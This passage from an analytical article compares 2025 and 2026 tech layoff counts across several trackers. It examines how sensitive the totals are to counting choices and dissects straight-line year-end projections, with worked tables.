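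The gap between the two counts was about 84,000 in late October 2025, when Layoffs.fyi passed 100,000, and it grew by roughly 38,000 before the end of the year. Layoffs at phone companies may account for some of that growth. In those months, Verizon's new chief executive said 13,000 employees would soon lose their jobs, according to IEEE ComSoc. A tracker that counts telecoms as tech would have added all 13,000.

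The trackers' counts were closer together in 2026. In early August, TrueUp's count was 1.4 times Layoffs.fyi's, compared with twice for 2025. This is probably because Oracle, Amazon and Meta made up so much of the 2026 total, and all the trackers list those companies. This is also why Layoffs.fyi could pass its 2025 total while TrueUp was still 29 per cent short of its own.

### How firm is the lead of 699?

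A lead of 699 jobs is about the size of one mid-sized layoff. Moving 350 jobs from the 2026 total to the 2025 total would reverse it, because each job moved lowers one total and raises the other. Moving only Zillow's 500 August cuts would therefore put 2025 ahead.

Free Press Journal's five largest entries for 2026 are Oracle, Amazon, Dell, Meta and Microsoft. They add up to 64,467 layoffs, or 52 per cent of the count, so a single decision about how to count any of them can change the total by many times the lead. The table shows how several such decisions would change the 2 September figures.

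| Change | 2026 | 2025 | 2026 minus 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 123,305 | 122,606 | +699 |
| Oracle at 30,000 instead of 21,000 | 132,305 | 122,606 | +9,699 |
| Dell's 11,000 moved to 2025 | 112,305 | 133,606 | −21,301 |
| Both the Oracle and Dell changes | 121,305 | 133,606 | −12,301 |
| Half of PayPal's 4,760 left for later years | 120,925 | 122,606 | −1,681 |

The Oracle change would restore the spring press estimate, which LatestLY's table uses. The Dell change is easier to defend, because Dell cut most of those jobs in 2025. PayPal's plan runs for two to three years, so leaving half of the cuts for later is also reasonable.

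Correcting Dell's dates consistently would reduce 2026's deficit. Dell's headcount also fell by about 10 per cent, or some 12,000 people, in the previous financial year, and Dell was on the 2025 lists. If Lee entered that fall in March 2025, most of it belongs in 2024. Moving both falls back a year gives a 2025 total of about 121,600, which still leaves 2026 about 9,300 behind. Any jobs Dell has cut since February 2026 would then belong in the 2026 count, but Dell isn't due to report its next year-end headcount until about March 2027.

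The lead of 5,930 on 10 September was more comfortable. It would survive the PayPal change but not the Dell one.

Lee can also revise the 2025 total, and may already have done so by more than 699. *Global tech companies with the highest layoffs* (2026), from Bangladesh's The Business Standard (unrelated to India's Business Standard), gave 124,201 layoffs at 271 companies for 2025, using data up to 16 March 2026. The summary doesn't name a tracker, but Layoffs.fyi is the likely source because its company count for 2025 rose from 257 in December to 278 by August.

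If the number came from Layoffs.fyi, Lee later lowered his 2025 total by 1,595, while adding seven companies. The 2026 count on 2 September would have been 896 short of the March figure.

The 2025 total of 122,549 that Helhoski and VanderKnyff gave in April doesn't rule this out. They had probably reused CRN's figure from 19 December, which had the same total and the same count of 257 companies.

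### Did layoffs come faster in 2026?

Because the 2026 count covers only eight months, the simplest way to compare it with the full-year 2025 total is by daily average. Layoffs.fyi recorded an average of 507 layoffs a day from January to August 2026, up 51 per cent from 336 a day in 2025.

TrueUp's figures show a much smaller rise, and its size depends on the date of the count. Index.dev gives the 2025 average as 674 layoffs a day. TrueUp had already passed 175,000 in early August 2026. If its count then grew steadily until 23 October, it was near 182,000 at the end of August, an average of 749 a day, or 11 per cent higher than in 2025. Dating the 175,000 count to 31 August instead would lower the 2026 average to 720 a day, or 7 per cent higher than in 2025.

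By the autumn, TrueUp's daily average for 2026 was no longer above its 2025 average. Its count grew by only about 270 a day between early August and 23 October, which lowered the 2026 average to 663 a day, 2 per cent below that of 2025.

Averages can mislead if layoffs came early in one year and late in the other, so comparing the counts on the same date in both years is fairer. Layoffs.fyi had counted 80,945 layoffs in 2025 by 17 August, according to LatestLY (2025). A later LatestLY (2025) article put the year's total at nearly 90,000 on 23 September. If the count rose steadily between those dates, it was about 84,400 at the end of August.

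RationalFX's count can stand in for TradingPlatforms' in 2025. Business Today (2025) reported 138,978 layoffs by 28 July 2025, with the same figures for Intel, TCS and Panasonic as RationalFX's data. RationalFX counted 180,094 by 1 October, so linear interpolation gives about 160,500 at the end of August. That estimate is consistent with the total of more than 166,000 that London Loves Tech (2025) reported some time in September.

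| Count at the end of August | 2025 | 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs.fyi | About 84,400 | 123,305 | 46% |
| Challenger technology cuts | 102,239 | 155,126 | 52% |
| RationalFX (2025) and TradingPlatforms (2026) | About 160,500 | About 169,600 | 6% |

The 2026 figure in the last row assumes that TradingPlatforms' count kept growing at its July rate. Using the lower press estimate of 4,000 layoffs at Cognizant instead of 15,000 turns the 6 per cent rise into a fall of about 1 per cent.

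All of these counts except that adjusted one were higher than a year earlier, but the rises ranged from slight to large. Dell accounts for part of the large rises, because Layoffs.fyi and Challenger both put its cuts in 2026. Removing Dell from Layoffs.fyi's 2026 count, while leaving the 2025 count unchanged, lowers the rise from 46 to 33 per cent.

Layoffs.fyi counted 81,747 layoffs in the first three months of 2026, more than it had counted by the middle of August in 2025. The 2026 figure comes from a reader's comment on the IEEE ComSoc post, and the comment seems to reproduce an article from Investor's Business Daily.

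That first-quarter figure probably counted 30,000 layoffs at Oracle. Counting 21,000 instead lowers it to 72,747, or 808 a day, and leaves 50,558 for April to August, or 330 a day. The 2025 average was 336 a day. If these figures are right, companies on Layoffs.fyi cut jobs no faster from April to August 2026 than in 2025 as a whole, and the rise in the daily average came from the large cuts at Amazon, Dell and Oracle before April.

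The number of companies making cuts rose by nearly half, from 179 by 17 August 2025 to 264 by 6 August 2026. IBTimes UK wrote that fewer companies were making cuts but that the cuts were bigger. It was comparing the 264 companies, which averaged 476 layoffs each, with the total for all of 2025, when 278 companies averaged 441. By 2 September the 2026 list had grown to 289 companies and the average had fallen to 427, below the 2025 average.

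### How do both years compare with 2022 and 2023?

The 2025 total was a low bar. It was the smallest of the four full years from 2022 to 2025 on Layoffs.fyi.

| Year | Layoffs | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 164,969 | 1,061 |
| 2023 | 262,682 | 1,186 |
| 2024 | 152,922 | 551 |
| 2025 | 122,606 | 278 |

The 2022 and 2023 figures come from IEEE ComSoc, which quoted them in spring 2024. Semjonova gives 165,269 for 2022, so Lee has changed at least one of the figures slightly since then.

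The 2 September 2026 count was less than half the 2023 total. Tech companies cut about 167,000 jobs in the first three months of 2023, more than Layoffs.fyi recorded in the first eight months of 2026.

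## What did the year-end projections predict, and how were they made?

On 14 September, the Russian technology news site CNews predicted in *ИТ-компании избавляются от сотрудников* (2026) that 128,500 people would lose their jobs by the end of the year, but it had mistaken a count of the layoffs up to 10 September for a forecast.

The other published forecasts were at least twice as high, ranging from 264,730 to 318,592. Most were made by assuming that layoffs would continue at the year's average daily rate so far until 31 December. Layoffs slowed after the spring, so those forecasts were very probably far too high.

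### How did CNews get 128,500?

CNews credits the number to Layoffs.fyi and says it took it from Business Standard. The two articles use the figure differently.

| | Business Standard, 11 September | CNews, 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layoffs | 128,536 | 128,500 |
| Period | 1 January to 10 September | All of 2026 |
| Comparison with 2025 | Already higher | Will be higher |

CNews wrote the whole story in the future tense. It said Oracle's staff "will" shrink by 21,000, although Oracle had reported that drop in June. Its headline rounds the total up to "almost 130,000".

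The prediction could have come true only if layoffs had stopped for the remaining 112 days of the year, or if Roger Lee had removed as many layoffs from his list as he added. A stop was unlikely, since CNews itself reported 6,300 layoffs in the first ten days of September.

Layoffs continued in October. EconoTimes' *October Tech Layoff Plans and Cuts Top 5,000, NDTV Profit Tally Says* (2026) reports a total for the month, compiled by an Indian business news outlet, that includes roughly 1,000 jobs at Netflix, 1,100 at eBay, 660 at HubSpot and 200 at TomTom. If Lee listed those four cuts at those sizes, they alone would take his count to about 131,500. However, eBay gave only a percentage and Reuters estimated the number of jobs, so Lee may have left that number blank.

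A large downward revision could still bring the final total close to 128,500. CNews would then be right by accident.

### How does a straight-line projection work?

A *straight-line projection* assumes that the average daily rate so far will continue to 31 December:

year-end projection = count × 365 ÷ days elapsed

Layoffs.fyi had counted 128,536 layoffs by 10 September, the 253rd day of the year, or 508 a day. At that rate, the full-year projection is 128,536 × 365 ÷ 253, or about 185,400, which is nearly 57,000 more than CNews predicted from the same count.

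A more cautious projection assumes no more giant layoffs. Without Oracle, Amazon, Dell and Meta, the count was 68,869, or 272 a day. Adding 112 days at that rate to the full count gives about 159,000, still far above 130,000.

The formula also works backwards. Multiplying a count by 365 and dividing by the published forecast gives the number of days the forecaster must have used. This is a quick way to check whether a forecast was calculated from the count printed beside it.

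### Which forecasts fit the formula?

| Forecast | Year-end total | Count or rate given | Days that reproduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RationalFX, by 9 March | 264,730 | 45,363 | About 62.5 |
| IBTimes UK, March | 265,000 | 704 a day | 376, more than a year |
| RationalFX, spring | 318,592 | 78,557 | 90, to 31 March |
| TradingPlatforms, mid-April | Over 300,000 | Over 80,000 | About 97, to 7 April |
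| TradingPlatforms, 26 June | 306,193 | None | Unknown |
| TradingPlatforms, July | 290,842 | 156,975 | 197, to 16 July |

RationalFX's spring forecast, which ITEdgeNews (2026) published, fits exactly: 78,557 × 365 ÷ 90 is 318,592.

The July forecast from TradingPlatforms also fits exactly, but the period reported for its layoff count is wrong. Oman Observer describes the 156,975 layoffs as a total for the first half of 2026, but that many layoffs in 181 days would project to about 316,600 for the year, not 290,842. Compare the Cloud put the firm's first-half total at about 154,000, which also suggests that the higher count ran into July.

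A similar mislabelling probably affected the April forecast. IANS's *Global tech layoffs hit 80,000 in Q1* (2026) describes the 80,000 as a first-quarter total and forecasts "over 3 lakh" (300,000) for the year. At the pace of 80,000 layoffs in 90 days, the full-year total would be about 324,000. If the count ran to 7 April, the total would be 301,000, which is closer to the article's forecast.

HR Dive gives the June forecast but not the layoff count it used. If the count ran to 26 June, the formula implies about 148,500 layoffs, which fits between TradingPlatforms' totals of 132,393 in late May and 153,965 on 2 July. The May date comes from *FinTech sector faces rising layoffs as firms shift to AI* (Prabhudesai, 2026), which IBS Intelligence published on 28 May, so the 132,393 total can't come from the June analysis. The rise of about 21,600 between the May and July totals therefore took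 five weeks, not one.

RationalFX's first year-end forecast was higher than its layoff count implied. The Manila Times' *Tech layoffs top 45,000 in early 2026* (2026) reports 45,363 layoffs from a study released on 9 March, the 68th day of the year. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 243,500 layoffs, slightly fewer than the 245,000 in 2025. RationalFX forecast 264,730, which would make 2026 worse than 2025.

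RationalFX most likely calculated the forecast of 264,730 from an earlier count and left it unchanged in the March study. Even if the March study's count stopped a few days before the release, no whole number of days gives exactly that figure. TechNode Global (2026) also gives the same forecast and mentions a surge in "the first month of 2026".

The IBTimes UK forecast of 265,000 layoffs seems to combine TrueUp's daily rate with the forecast from RationalFX's March study. The article takes its rate of 704 layoffs a day from TrueUp, but 704 × 365 is 256,960, about 8,000 short of 265,000. RationalFX's forecast of 264,730 rounds to 265,000, and the article cites RationalFX elsewhere. The article also attributes more than 9,200 layoffs to AI and calls them "roughly one in five" of the year's total. They are about a fifth of RationalFX's 45,363 but only about 16 per cent of TrueUp's 59,121.

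### Why do the projections swing so much?

A few very large layoffs make up much of each count. The formula multiplies them along with all the others, by about four on day 90.

Oracle sent its termination emails on 31 March, the last day of RationalFX's spring count. The firm's disputed figure of 25,254 for Oracle raised its year-end forecast from about 216,200 to 318,592. The formula worked as if Oracle or another company would make a cut of that size every three months.

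Amazon had the same effect earlier in the year. If RationalFX based its projection of 264,730 on January alone, it must have counted about 22,500 layoffs that month. Amazon's 16,000 would have made up 71 per cent of that count.

In a simplified example, companies lay off a total of 300 workers a day all year, and one company also cuts 20,000 jobs on a single day. The year's total is 129,500 no matter when the large cut happens. The table shows the projection a forecaster would make on each date.

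| Date of projection | If the large cut comes on 31 January | If it comes on 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 345,000 | 109,500 |
| 30 June | 149,800 | 109,500 |
| 30 September | 136,200 | 109,500 |

A cut of 20,000 jobs early in the year makes the first projections much too high, though the error shrinks as the year goes on, while the same cut late in the year leaves every earlier projection 20,000 too low.

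TrueUp's counts swung in much the same way as the January column, though their peak came in May.

| Date of count | Layoffs | Straight-line projection |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 March | 59,121 | 257,000 |
| About 9 April | 91,679 | 338,000 |
| Mid-May | 135,700 | 367,000 |
| Early August | 175,196 | 295,000 |
| 23 October | 196,349 | 242,000 |

The April row is less certain than the others. It comes from onJob.io's *Global Layoffs 2026 Stats & Job Cuts Forecast for 2027* (2026), a recruitment site's blog post that doesn't name a tracker. The post gives 227 layoff events and an average of 926 job losses a day, the same kind of figures that TrueUp publishes. It appeared on 25 May, but the average implies that the count was about six weeks old by then. If the count is TrueUp's, it rose by 32,558 in about 15 days, and TrueUp's entry of 30,000 for Oracle would account for nearly all of the increase.

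Oracle dominated Layoffs.fyi's spring figures too. TechRadar's *New figures show March 2026 was the worst month* (2026) attributes 30,000 of the tracker's roughly 38,000 March layoffs to the company. Lee later lowered that entry to 21,000. A correction of 9,000 on day 90 would lower the year-end projection by 36,500.

A wrong date can distort a projection even more. eWeek's *Tech Sector Cuts 45,800 Jobs in March* (2026), published on 29 April, gives 92,272 layoffs as the Layoffs.fyi total for the first quarter. The formula would then project 374,000 for the year. But LatestLY's table with the same total includes Meta's April cuts, so the count must extend into the second half of that month. Dating it to 29 April lowers the projection to 283,000.

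### Do layoffs follow a seasonal pattern?

The clearest pattern, at least in Challenger's technology figures, is that there are fewer job cuts at the end of the year. November and December make up about 17 per cent of the year's days but had only 9 per cent of the technology cuts in 2025.

About 10 per cent of the cuts in 2024 came in November and December. Gizmodo (2025) quotes 120,470 cuts for January to October 2024, and Burleigh (2026) reports that the 2025 total was 15 per cent higher than the 2024 total, which implies about 134,000 cuts in 2024. Projecting the January to October pace over the full year would have given a total 8 per cent too high in 2024 and 10 per cent too high in 2025.

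CME Group notes that layoffs across all industries also usually drop in summer, and that Challenger doesn't adjust its figures for the season. A projection based on a spring count doesn't account for that drop.

Straight-line projections are less reliable early in the year. Layoffs.fyi counted about 167,000 layoffs in the first quarter of 2023, according to a comment on the IEEE ComSoc post. At that pace, the full-year total would have been 677,000, which is 2.6 times the actual total of 262,682.

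In 2025, by contrast, the method worked well for most of the year. The table shows the method applied to Challenger's counts of technology job cuts, using first-quarter figures from *Tech Layoffs Jump 40% in Q1’26 as AI Fever Spikes* (Quinn, 2026).

| Count to the end of | 2025 cuts | 2025 projection | 2026 cuts | 2026 projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 37,097 | 150,400 | 52,050 | 211,100 |
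| June | 76,214 | 153,700 | 139,156 | 280,600 |
| August | 102,239 | 153,600 | 155,126 | 233,000 |
| October | 141,159 | 169,500 | 171,501 | 205,900 |
| November | 153,536 | 167,800 | 178,450 | 195,000 |

The actual total for 2025 was 154,445, so the projections from March to August were all within 3 per cent of it. This was partly luck, because a surge in October and a low count in December roughly cancelled out. US tech companies announced 33,281 cuts in October 2025, up from 5,639 in September, but only 909 in December.

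Projecting from RationalFX's 2025 count produces the opposite error, a total that is too low. IEEE ComSoc's post gives the firm's count as more than 184,000 layoffs up to 21 October, which projects to about 228,400 for the full year at the same daily rate. The firm's final total was 244,851, about 16,400 higher. Amazon announced 14,000 cuts within days of the October count.

### How do the forecasts compare with the latest counts?

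Within weeks, layoffs were running below the pace in TradingPlatforms' July forecast, which assumed 797 a day after 16 July. By 8 August, when IANS reported a total of 163,427, the firm's count had risen by only 6,452 in 23 days, or 281 a day.

Gonzales reported TrueUp's count of 23 October, which gives a straight-line projection of 242,000 layoffs for the year. That is slightly below TrueUp's total for 2025, although IBTimes UK had used TrueUp's rate in March to suggest that 2026 would be worse. Even 242,000 may be too high, because TrueUp had added only about 270 layoffs a day since early August. At that pace it would end the year near 215,000, whereas reaching 265,000 would take almost 1,000 a day.

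EconoTimes reports that eBay and HubSpot expect to complete most of their October cuts in the first quarter of 2027, so some of the people in TrueUp's year-end total will probably still be employed at the end of 2026.

The most recent figures are from Challenger, Gray & Christmas's November report, published on 3 December. Employers across all industries announced 71 per cent more cuts in November than in October, but tech companies announced only 6,949, 44 per cent fewer than in November 2025. That brought the technology total for the year to 178,450, and the increase over the same period of 2025 had narrowed to 16 per cent.

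If tech companies announce as many cuts in December as they did in December 2025, Challenger's technology total will end the year near 179,400. If they match November's number instead, the total will be about 185,400. For the total to reach the 280,600 that the formula gave at the end of June, tech companies would have to announce about 102,000 cuts in December, more than US employers in all industries announced in May.
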